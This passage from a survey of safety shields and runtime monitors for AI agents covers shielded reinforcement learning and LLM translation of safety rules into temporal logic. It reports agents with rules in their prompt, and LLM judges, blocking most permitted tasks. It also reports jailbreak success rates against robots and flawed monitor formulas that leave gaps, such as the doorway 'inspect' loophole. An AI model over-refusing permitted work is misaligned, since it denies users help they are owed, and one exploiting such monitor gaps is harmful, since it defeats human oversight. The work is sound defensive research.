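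If an agent learned the safety rule during training, its designer could remove the shield later, which would help when the shield is too cautious or takes too much computing time. But the agent may not learn the rule, because it learns the value of an action by trying it, and the shield prevents it from trying unsafe ones.

In the example of the cart near the cliff, the shield always blocks acceleration in cell 2 at speed 1, so the agent never learns that accelerating there is fatal. If a neural network estimates the values, it has to extrapolate from cells 0 and 1, where accelerating is safe and gets the cart to its destination sooner. Once the shield is removed, the agent may rate accelerating in cell 2 as the best choice.

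*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own color first or to cut off the other snake. The shield works out the risk of each corridor while the snake is on its way to the next crossing, looking 15 steps ahead.

One experiment compared four ways of training a neural network. The first version had no shield. The second had a strict shield that blocked every move with a collision risk above 1%. The third had the same shield and also lost 100 points for each blocked move, even though the move never took place. The fourth had this penalty too, but its shield blocked only moves with a risk above 50%. During training, all the shielded versions earned more reward than the unshielded one.

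They then stopped the training and had each final policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield. These are the results for a snake that they rewarded for aggressive play:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield and penalty | 741 | 925 |

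When tested without a shield, the policy trained without one clearly did best. It also had the fewest collisions in tests during training. When tested with a shield, all four policies did about equally well, and the differences could be due to chance. A more cautious snake, which earned its reward mainly from apples, showed the same pattern, although the strict shield with a penalty reduced its collisions considerably. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

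Carr and colleagues were more optimistic, stating in their abstract that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield, so a designer can eventually switch it off. They trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed it either suddenly or gradually, by slowly lowering the probability that it was active from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, counting at most one per episode and averaged across the six tasks.

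| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The optimistic conclusion holds only when the shield is removed gradually, and even then not perfectly. Agents committed about 100 times as many violations after a sudden switch-off as after a gradual one. Carr and colleagues explain that an agent relies too much on the shield if it loses it all at once.

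Much of the disagreement with the Snake results probably comes from what happened after the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues tested policies that could no longer learn, while the agents of Carr and colleagues kept learning, and violations now reduced their reward. When the shield is switched off gradually, an agent can occasionally make a move that the shield would have blocked, while the shield still prevents most other accidents. The agent learns about the danger from the accidents that do happen, so the 27 violations helped it become safe.

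The unshielded agents also differed greatly between the two studies. In Snake, the unshielded agent was a strong player that won 87% of its games. In the six grid tasks, unshielded agents often failed to learn the task, like the one that hid in the corner. This may be why even switching the shield off suddenly in the grid tasks led to half as many violations as training without one, while in Snake it was worse than training without one.

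Missing information is a less likely explanation. Carr and colleagues gave the agents in their switch-off tests the shield's list of possible states, but the snake already saw the whole board, and its collision rule requires no memory. In the maze with traps, they also gave an unshielded agent all the shield's information, including which actions the shield would allow. That agent still did much worse than a shielded one that saw only the raw observations.

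Penalties for blocked moves helped the snake, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes too early. The shield blocks a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent doesn't learn which move causes the crash. Another possible reason is that the penalty is the same for every blocked move. Losing a game deducts 100 points, so a move with a 2% risk of collision loses an unshielded learner about 2 points on average. The strict shield deducted 100 points for that move, the same as for a certain crash, so the agent couldn't tell a small risk from a large one.

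The strictness of the shields doesn't explain the results either. The shields in the six grid tasks allowed no risk, yet suddenly removing them still led to hundreds of violations. Separating these explanations would require phasing out the shield gradually in Snake, or stopping the learning in the grid tasks as soon as the shield is removed, and neither team did this.

The satellite results support the more pessimistic view. The policies that Reed and colleagues trained behind a shield proposed unacceptable actions about half the time, although the researchers did not test them without it. The agents received no penalty when the shield replaced an action, so training did little to discourage such proposals. For now, leaving the shield on is the sensible choice. A designer who has to remove it should do so gradually, in a simulator or another setting where a few dozen accidents do no harm.

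### How much the tasks varied

The argument for keeping safety rules separate from the task depends on the shield staying the same when the task changes. The table shows how far the main experiments tested this.

| Study | What changed behind the same safety rule | Model behind the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | nothing; one task per environment | exact for the grid worlds, simplified for the car and tank |
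| Jansen and colleagues | the maze, with a new shield for each | exact maze, estimated opponents |
| Könighofer and colleagues | apple positions; separate agents had different rewards and maps | exact map, probabilistic model of the opponent |
| Carr and colleagues | nothing; one task per environment | exact list of possible transitions |
| Xiao and colleagues | the number of agents and their targets | correct in the main tests, learned in the last |
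| Reed and colleagues | orbits and targets; only one of two task formulas had a shield | estimated from simulations |
| Feng and colleagues | train tracks | correct equations with unknown numbers |
| Pranger and Könighofer | nothing; one task per environment | exact, generated from the environment |

Most of this evidence concerns a single fixed task. The studies that varied something usually varied a location or a layout, and the agent had trained on the same kind of variation. For example, a satellite that photographs a new target is still doing the task it trained on. None of these eight studies trained an agent to follow instructions and then gave it unfamiliar ones while keeping the shield unchanged.

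The models were also better than a designer could usually expect. Two studies used an exact model throughout, and two more used one in some tests. The satellite study is the most realistic in this respect, and its shields let through a few violations. In all eight studies, the people who tested the shields had helped design them.

A direct test would combine a shield with a policy that accepts LTL formulas as instructions. The researchers would compute the shield once, give the agent tasks it had never seen, and compare its safe success rate with and without the shield. The main unknown is how many of those tasks the shielded agent would complete.

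## Turning safety rules in ordinary language into formulas

In the experiments so far, researchers began with a formula, usually about collisions or flat batteries. The owner of a household robot is more likely to begin with a sentence such as "do not leave the stove on unattended". Turning the sentence into something a shield can enforce takes four steps:

1. Naming the hazards. Someone has to think of the stove, because a shield offers no protection against a hazard that nobody listed.
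2. Choosing the propositions. The stove rule needs at least *on* and *present*, and the designer must decide whether a sleeping adult or a four-year-old counts as present.
3. Detecting the propositions in the world. The labelling function has to work out from cameras and sensors whether they are true.
4. Writing the formula that connects the propositions over time.

A mistake in any of these steps makes the shield enforce the wrong rule. The shield's proof of correctness still holds, because it covers only the finished formula and the labels.

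### Three formulas for one stove

The most literal translation is G(on → present), which means that whenever the stove is on, somebody is present. A robot cannot enforce this formula while the stove is on, because people can walk away. If a man frying onions leaves the kitchen to answer the door, he violates the rule before the robot can turn off the stove. If only the robot can light the stove, its shield can prevent violations by never letting it do so. If people can light the stove too, the starting state is outside the winning region and no shield exists.

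A more practical version gives the robot one step to react:

G((on ∧ ¬present) → X ¬on)

If the stove is on with nobody there, it must be off at the next step. A robot that can switch the stove off by radio can comply, as long as nobody switches it back on in the same step, but one that has to turn the knob by hand would have to stay at the stove whenever anyone was cooking. The formula also requires the stove to go off even if the man is back at the next step. Replacing X ¬on with X(¬on ∨ present) removes that requirement, and the rule then bans leaving the stove on and unattended for two steps in a row.

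The designer can allow more time. Let u stand for on ∧ ¬present. The formula

G ¬(u ∧ X u ∧ XX u ∧ XXX u ∧ XXXX u)

bans five unattended steps in a row, so the robot has four actions in which to reach the stove and switch it off.

Now suppose the man leaves after the first step, and the stove burns unattended for two steps before the robot switches it off for good. The trace is

{on, present}, {on}, {on}, {}.

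| Rule | Verdict on this trace | Time the robot has to react |
|---|---|---|
| G(on → present) | violated at step 2 | none |
| G((on ∧ ¬present) → X ¬on) | violated at step 3 | one action |
| No five unattended steps in a row | satisfied | four actions |

The English sentence doesn't determine which formula is right. To choose, the designer needs to know how quickly an unattended pan can catch fire and how long a step lasts. Leaving the stove for five steps is harmless if each step lasts one second, but not if each lasts five minutes. The five-step rule also allows the man to leave the stove on almost unattended all day if he looks in at every fifth step, because the count restarts each time.

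The rule can also restrict tasks that have nothing to do with cooking. The man might leave at any moment, so while the stove is on, the five-step rule's shield has to keep the robot close enough to switch it off within four actions. If someone tells the robot to fetch the mail from the end of the drive, the robot has to wait until dinner is ready. The designer may not notice this restriction until the algorithm has computed the winning region.

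### How well language models translate rules

Few people can read such formulas, let alone write them, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the rules. Published accuracy ranges from below 10% to 100%, mostly because the studies measure different things.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents built on language models. They call specification the bottleneck, citing a finding that only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the intended meaning. This range is one of the most pessimistic figures, and they took it from an earlier survey, which took it from a single benchmark.

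That benchmark has little to do with safety rules. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write planning problems in PDDL, a language that describes a starting situation and a goal for planning software. The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o, without extra training, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but it wrote the right problem only 24.8% of the time. The upper figure of 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that they had trained on the task. Many of the errors were slips in PDDL conventions, such as declaring object types in versions of the puzzles that have none.

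Dantas and colleagues used the GRADE scale to rate the certainty of the evidence for their nine main claims. They gave this claim and six others the lowest grade, which by their definition means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The PDDL result shows that a model can write fluent, valid formal statements that are wrong, but it is a poor estimate of how well current models write LTL.

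Recent models do much better in the most direct test. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement's meaning. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%. Stronger models have come out since, and the best of them would probably score higher.

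The average hides a weakness that matters for safety. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer had this form, with e and h for the special conditions:

G((selected ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X permitted)

This formula grants permission when neither condition holds. When e holds, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever happens next, and the formula never prohibits anything. A shield needs the other half of the sentence, roughly G((e ∨ h) → ¬permitted). People often phrase safety rules as permissions with an exception, as in "you may vacuum the bedrooms unless someone is asleep". The models also did poorly on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen. They translated it correctly 27% of the time, and their errors often came from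 translating only one half of it.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports far lower figures. Quansah and Bonnah trained a specialized system on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and 27.8% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference formula. General-purpose models from 2024 reached at most 15.4%. The older models help explain the gap, as do the many deeply nested formulas and the scoring, which accepted only one reading of each sentence. When a sentence has two reasonable readings, as in the stove example, a model fails if it picks the one the scoring doesn't accept. The other study's hand-grading of 15 requirements may be too generous, so the two studies mostly show how much the result depends on the test.

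Quansah and Bonnah's findings about the errors are more useful for a designer. Their software rejects formulas that are malformed, contradictory or true of every trace. These checks caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas. In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that passed the checks, 41 had an operator applied to the wrong part of the sentence, and 28 confused similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until". The weak version, written p W q, doesn't require q ever to happen. In the earlier door example, the designer meant ¬open W permitted. Writing U instead of W can give the shield a rule that it cannot enforce.

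*LTLGuard* (2026) reports that smaller models did best with both relevant worked examples and software that keeps the output grammatical. The gains were largest for models that were initially weak at LTL.

### Matching words to the world

These studies mostly score finished formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures the translation steps separately. In one example, a warehouse robot must at every moment be taking a "long chair" to the loading dock, waiting, or searching for a "glass for alcoholic beverage". The software first replaces the three activities with placeholders A, B and C, then translates "at every moment, at least one of A, B or C holds" into a formula, and finally matches each placeholder to a condition defined for the robot, such as deliver(bench, loading_dock).

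Translating the sentence with placeholders was easy. A small model trained to do this got every formula right on the three new sets of test sentences, although all the sentences came from 43 templates. Finding the phrases was also fairly reliable, with the best model scoring 93 to 97%. Matching them to known conditions was much harder. In the warehouse, the best model matched only 34% of phrases correctly, even with a full description of the robot's world in its prompt, and got every phrase right in only 13% of sentences.

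The best complete system scored between 46% and 60%, depending on the setting. These scores may be too high, because they almost exactly equal the share of formulas that correctly classified one good and one bad example trace, which a wrong formula can do by chance.

The models tested were no larger than GPT-4.1-mini, so the exact numbers are out of date. The contrast between the steps is more informative and fits what Newcomb and Ochoa saw in newer models. They found 29 badly formulated propositions among the wrong formulas, and concluded that the formulas were often better than the propositions in them. They suggest giving the model a list of propositions in advance, which a shield's designer needs anyway for the labelling function.

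None of these tests uses a camera, so they leave out the detection step. They also start from a written rule, so they don't measure whether anyone would have thought of the hazard.

Even 83% accuracy is too low for a set of safety rules. If a model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.83 and the errors are independent, it gets ten rules right with probability 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16%. When safety rules are kept separate from the task, the designer translates them once instead of once per instruction, which makes it practical to have an expert check every formula.

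### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that relies on this kind of check. A designer writes prohibitions in English, and GPT-4 turns them into LTL. As in the warehouse example, the software finds the phrases that refer to objects, matches them to a list of known objects and translates the sentence with placeholders. An expert then checks the formula. The paper cites research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

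The software joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. A second language model, the planner, proposes the robot's actions one at a time. The automaton, not a language model, determines whether each action would violate a rule. If it would, the monitor rejects the action, and a language model writes an explanation that goes into the planner's prompt. In one example, the planner proposes walking to the bathroom, receives an explanation that the robot must enter the living room first, and revises its plan.

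The system can enforce some liveness properties too, because its tasks end. One rule required the robot to visit a statue at some point after being in the hallway. When the planner tried to finish without doing so, the monitor rejected the "done" command, and the planner added the visit. This wouldn't work for a robot that patrols indefinitely, since it never issues that command.

Yang, Raman and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules at a time. In one series, all the rules limited when or how many times the robot could enter each of four rooms. In the other, the rules also covered how it handled objects, such as requiring it to close the fridge after opening it.

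| Agent | Room rules: task completed | Room rules: no violation | Object rules: task completed | Object rules: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

These figures imply that, in both series, the safe success rate rose from 56% with the rules in the prompt to 98% with checked formulas. Unchecked formulas gave worse results on both counts. A mistranslated rule can permit something dangerous or block an action the task requires.

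A real four-legged robot then had to follow up to ten rules. With the rules in its prompt, it followed them all in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. With checked formulas, it followed them all in every run and completed 98% of the tasks.

The test conditions were favourable. The planner's prompt contained a worked example with the correct sequence of actions, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. Each task also came with its own set of rules, so the experiment didn't test whether one set could serve many tasks. The system itself has no model of the physical environment. It checks whether the automaton can still reach an acceptable state, but not whether the robot can physically get there, so it would not have detected the danger of the cliff in the cart example.

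The prompt itself shows how easily mistakes slip past people who know LTL. It teaches the model to translate by example, and one of the examples is the sentence "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A". The formula beside it is

¬grabbed(A) W at(B),

which means that the robot must not pick up A until it has been to B. If A is a pair of oven gloves and B is the stove, the robot has to go to the stove without them. The correct formula is ¬at(B) W grabbed(A).

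Another example in the prompt translates "if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later" as G(on → F ¬on). The translation is faithful, but the rule would be a poor one for a stove, because the robot could leave the stove burning for hours as long as it switched it off before declaring the task finished.

### RoboGuard

An expert can check ten formulas about a known apartment, but a robot that explores unfamiliar buildings needs formulas about objects that nobody knew would be there. RoboGuard, the system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), therefore takes only general rules in advance and has a language model turn them into formulas on the spot.

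Before the robot starts, the designer supplies a description of its commands and a few rules in English. The rules in the experiments were "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects. A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, reads the map, reasons about each rule in turn and writes formulas for the current scene. If the map contains a person, it might write G ¬goto(person_1). This model never receives the user's instruction, so the instruction cannot make it drop a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model.

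A separate language model plans the robot's actions. RoboGuard turns the plan into a sequence of propositions and runs it through an automaton built from the safety formulas. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard withholds the plan and returns the safety formula instead.

The tests focused on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. Ravichandran and colleagues used seven kinds of harmful request, including colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and finding the worst place to detonate a bomb. They tested ten phrasings of each in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack.

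| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Harmful, with a fixed jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, with an automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state while refining the prompt succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak worked in all trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. In a simulated office, the attack succeeded 4.3% of the time when the trusted model reasoned step by step before writing formulas and 12.8% when it wrote them directly.

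These are strong results for a system with only three short rules. But the paper's formal guarantee is that the robot's plans will satisfy the formulas the trusted model wrote, and nobody checks those formulas. One of the paper's own illustrations shows how they can go wrong. The trusted model reasons that the robot must not block a doorway, so if it goes there it "must leave immediately". It then writes

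G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)).

F means "eventually", so the formula doesn't require the robot to leave immediately. Its propositions also represent commands, not positions. If a plan sends the robot to the doorway and then has it inspect something from there, the robot is still standing in the exit, but the plan satisfies the formula because "inspect" is a different command from "goto". A better formula would be G(in_doorway → X ¬in_doorway), which needs a proposition about where the robot is. For the same reason, G ¬goto(person_1) doesn't stop the robot from hitting the person on its way somewhere else, so separate collision-avoidance software has to prevent that.

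The formulas also depend on the map. In another example, a user tells the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contains nobody, so RoboGuard has no rule to apply and lets the robot explore. Once the robot detects a person, the trusted model writes the rule and RoboGuard blocks the next command. This works if the robot detects the person in time. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as one of RoboGuard's two main limitations.

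RoboGuard's safety rules are therefore only partly fixed before the task. The English rules are fixed, and the formulas don't depend on the instruction, which is why jailbreaks mostly fail. But the formulas do depend on the scene, and a new task can take the robot to a new scene. An expert's check of a fixed formula covers every later task, whereas RoboGuard's trusted model translates the rules again for each scene and can make a new mistake each time.

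Rules that depend on the past are also a problem. RoboGuard's published algorithm starts the automaton from its initial state for each plan. With a rule like the one about washing a cart between chemicals and food, each new plan would erase the record that the cart had carried chemicals, unless the map happened to show that the cart was dirty.

A designer could recover more of the original arrangement with templates. An expert would check a formula such as "never enter a region that contains x" once, and ordinary software would fill in x for every hazard on the map. The language model would only have to identify which objects are hazards. It could still misidentify them, but it could no longer mix up temporal operators such as "next" and "eventually". However, the templates would cover only the kinds of rule that the expert foresaw.

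### Whether harm can be formalized

These design choices reflect a disagreement about how fully anyone can write down what people mean by harm. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that a designer can't list every way a robot might cause harm in an open-ended setting, and that what counts as harm depends on context. A delivery robot should stay out of a construction site, for example, but a rescue robot may have to go into one. By contrast, guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and others, calls for proofs that an AI system meets a mathematical safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. These proofs are useful only if someone can write that specification.

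The safety property G ¬harm is easy to write, but it moves the whole difficulty into the labelling function, which would have to recognize harm from sensor data. Many harms leave no sign at the time. For example, a robot carrying a bomb into a building makes the same movements as one carrying a parcel.

A shield must also identify which actions lead to harm before the harm occurs, so its abstraction would have to include explosives, contagion and anything else that can turn a harmless-looking action into an injury. This is feasible for stopping distances, but nobody has a finite model of everything that could follow from handing a stranger a package.

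LTL can't express some harms. On a common definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition compares the actual run with one that didn't happen, but an LTL formula describes a single run. Schneider's monitors can't enforce strict secrecy for the same reason.

Supporters of formal rules can reply that a list of specific hazards is useful even without a definition of harm, because agents often break even the rules that people can easily write down. The robot with more than five simple rules in its prompt broke at least one of them every time, and a checked formula solved the problem completely. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of agents in web, mobile and physical settings on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety constraints.

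Another approach is to restrict side effects instead of harm. Weld and Etzioni did this in 1994 with constraints such as *dont-disturb*, which protects a condition regardless of why it matters. Such a rule can prevent unforeseen harms, but it also blocks harmless changes. A rule generated by RoboGuard's trusted model had a similar trade-off. It forbade the robot to inspect a drill because a drill could hurt someone, so it would also block a carpenter's request to look for one.

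The partial approach is convincing within its limits. Its main danger is that people may think the list covers all of safety. Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker using a wrong formula can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan. An incomplete list has the same effect, and the report can give the robot's owner a reason to relax that an unguarded robot would not.

Constitutional AI instead leaves the rules in ordinary language, as a written list of principles, and trains a language model to follow them. It can cover vague ideas such as cruelty or disrespect, for which nobody has a formula. Dantas and colleagues object that the principles can conflict and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them.

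The two approaches can be combined. A language model could judge whether a message is threatening and supply the answer as a proposition, while a formula such as G(threatening → X ¬send) forbids sending at the next step. The shield's proof would cover the timing and the memory, but not the model's judgement. If the model missed 2% of threatening messages, the shield would let those through, even if an expert had carefully checked the formula.

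## Shields around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by producing text. To look up an order, for example, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. A shield checks each call against the safety rules and the record of earlier calls, and the software runs the tool only if the call passes.

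Labelling the trace is easier for a language-model agent than for a robot because the labelling function needs no camera. Each step consists of a tool, its arguments and its result, so software can usually decide a proposition such as "the agent called the refund tool" by comparing text.

Doing nothing is also usually safe for a language-model agent. A booking agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, whereas the cart near the cliff needed a winning region because it could reach a state from which no action would save it. If every rule has the form "never do this until that has happened", the agent can always comply by doing nothing. The designer then needs only a monitor that blocks each forbidden call just before it runs, with no abstraction.

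Refusing to act no longer works when the agent's surroundings keep changing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026) that an agent that refuses to steer a car towards safety can cause a crash.

After blocking a call, the software can substitute a safe action, make the model write a different call, or return an explanation and wait for the next proposal. All three enforce the rule, but they differ in how often the agent still completes its task.

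### A walking robot that takes orders in English

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes the shield most similar to those in the earlier sections, which substitutes safe actions. The shield was computed for a simulated four-legged robot that receives an order in ordinary language at every step. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns each order into a pattern of 17 bits. Eight bits encode which feet touch the ground now and next, two encode the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop), four encode a speed from 0 to 15, and three encode turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the robot's surroundings, including the terrain, the slope, the nearest obstacle and the battery level.

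The 37 bits have about 137 billion possible combinations. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore wrote the rules as comparisons between numbers and used the "modulo theories" method to reduce them to a finite game. One rule limits the speed to level 3 on slippery ground. Others forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping with a nearly empty battery. In the game, the surroundings can change without warning; for example, flat ground can become slippery.

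The language model and a small program that checks its output convert every sentence, even "Let's dance like a kangaroo," into a valid bit pattern. The shield then passes the pattern on or replaces it with a safe one. Because the shield reads only bits, its guarantee doesn't depend on what the person typed or how well the model translated it.

The tests covered four versions of the robot, with 120 runs of 1,000 steps for each. In some, a second language model took the person's place and planned the robot's movements.

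| Source of the orders | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

These are violations of the same formulas that the shield enforces, so the zeros follow from the proof and mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They don't show that a real robot would stay upright. The rule limits speed on slippery ground, but whether level 3 is slow enough depends on the robot's weight, its feet and the ground. Rodríguez and Sánchez left such physics out because a small finite model can't capture it.

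They also didn't measure whether the robot completed any tasks. The best available clue to how much the shield hindered the robot is its speed. In a separate test with vague or playful orders, the average speed level fell from about 11 without the shield to about 7 with it.

The explanations in the last row of the table come from a third use of the language model. Whenever the shield corrects an order, the model generates a description of the correction and the reason for it, which the planning model receives before giving its next order. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, these explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 per robot version to 17.

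In the Snake experiments, the learner could tell from a penalty only that the shield had blocked a move. A language model can read that the ground was slippery and apply this to the next slippery patch without further training. But the planner never received the formal rules, so part of the improvement may come from discovering them. A planner given the rules in its prompt from the start might do as well.

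### Agent-C and the order of tool calls

Customer service rules are mostly about the sequence of actions. A shop's agent must identify a customer before opening their order, and it must send a refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented Agent-C, a system for rules like these. Its rule language has operators such as *Before* and *After*, and a rule can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls and to the shop's database.

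A plain LTL rule with the propositions *identified* and *open order* would let the agent identify Anna and then open Ben's order. The rule in Agent-C prevents this by requiring the result of an earlier identification to match the order's owner.

Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to check whether the trace can be continued so that the finished trace satisfies every rule. If it cannot, Agent-C rejects the call. This is the same test as Alpern and Schneider's P′, the smallest safety property that contains the rule, because it rejects a trace exactly when no continuation can satisfy the rule.

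A shield's game is more demanding because it considers the worst that the environment can do, while Agent-C's solver needs only one continuation that satisfies the rules. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. The solver permits opening a file because the agent could close it later. If the closing tool turns out to be broken, the agent ends the session with the file open, and Agent-C marks the ending as an error.

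Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace complies before Agent-C issues a call, meaning that some continuation satisfies the rules, it still complies afterwards. They also proved that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. For rules of the "never before" kind, this is as strong as a shield's guarantee, because no later event can make an acceptable trace violate them.

When the solver rejects a call, Agent-C makes the model write another. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C controls the text as the model produces it, so it can delete the rejected call back to the tool's name and sample again, with a penalty on the earlier choice. Commercial models don't give outsiders this control, so Agent-C has to request a complete new call. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, deleting and resampling completed 42% of retail tasks and wasted far less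 text than requesting new calls, which completed 37%.

The tests used τ-bench, a collection of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Each domain has a written policy. The table shows the share of runs without a violation and the safe success rate. No run with Agent-C had a violation.

| Model | Domain | No violation, unguarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, Agent-C |
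|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

Agent-C doubled the open model's safe success rate but raised the rates of the two commercial models by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The 2026 conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that the rate for both domains together rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

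Agent-C helped strong models more when the customer was dishonest. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 extra tasks per domain in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of the retail tasks, even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of these tasks.

The solver's checks and the repeated sampling in Agent-C made runs with Qwen3-32B 44% longer on average. The rules did not always need to be written by hand. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy text, Qwen3-8B achieved the same results as with handwritten rules.

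### Proofs, hand-written rules and learned judgement

Many other systems check an agent's actions, and their promises differ greatly. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, stayed close to the temporal logic of the earlier sections. Their system, ContrAgent, uses LTL on finite traces, with formulas such as

(¬refund U policy_check) ∨ G ¬refund.

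This has the same form as the corrected door rule, with a refund in place of opening the door and a policy check in place of permission. Other rules limit how often an action can happen, for example by allowing at most two transfers. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must meet. A language model can draft the formulas, but a person reviews them, and software then turns each assumption and guarantee into a finite automaton.

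With the two-part form, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption about the environment separately and can withhold the input that caused it from the agent. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues let every action through when such an assumption fails.

ContrAgent's checks follow exactly from the trace and the formulas, without relying on a language model's output. But it doesn't solve a game against the environment, and its step-by-step method may detect a violation some time after it first becomes unavoidable.

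Xiao and colleagues tested it on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The domains' rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

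The prompt and the judging model achieved safety largely by refusing too much, and longer rule lists made this worse. When tasks had at least ten constraints, the agent with the rules in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed 77% or more. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks but completed 68% of permitted ones, because the automaton can't make up for a model that can't do the task. Two of the team's three members work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so the team has a commercial interest in these results.

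The other systems give weaker assurances. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, AgentSpec uses hand-written rules, each with a trigger, a condition on the current situation and a response such as blocking. These rules are as predictable as an automaton, but they can't express everything in a policy. Kamath and colleagues tested AgentSpec on τ-bench, where policies often depend on the shop's database, and 65 to 86% of ordinary runs had no violation. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules with probabilities attached, so it estimates whether an action complies.

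Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to recognize actions that will lead to harm and to replace them. They define safety as avoiding bad outcomes, such as a collision or an overdrawn budget. For each situation, the model learns to estimate how close the agent would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If the model estimates that a proposed action would bring the agent too close, a learned backup policy chooses the action instead. The method is structured like a shield with a winning region and needs no hand-written model of the environment, but the region is a network's estimate.

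| System | What decides whether an action passes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SafeTap | a shield computed from a game | proof for every order and every modeled environment |
| Agent-C | a solver that examines the trace | proof for every issued call and every normal ending |
| ContrAgent | automata built from reviewed formulas | exact check of the recorded calls |
| AgentSpec | hand-written trigger rules | exact check of the conditions someone wrote |
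| ShieldAgent | rules with probabilities | estimate |
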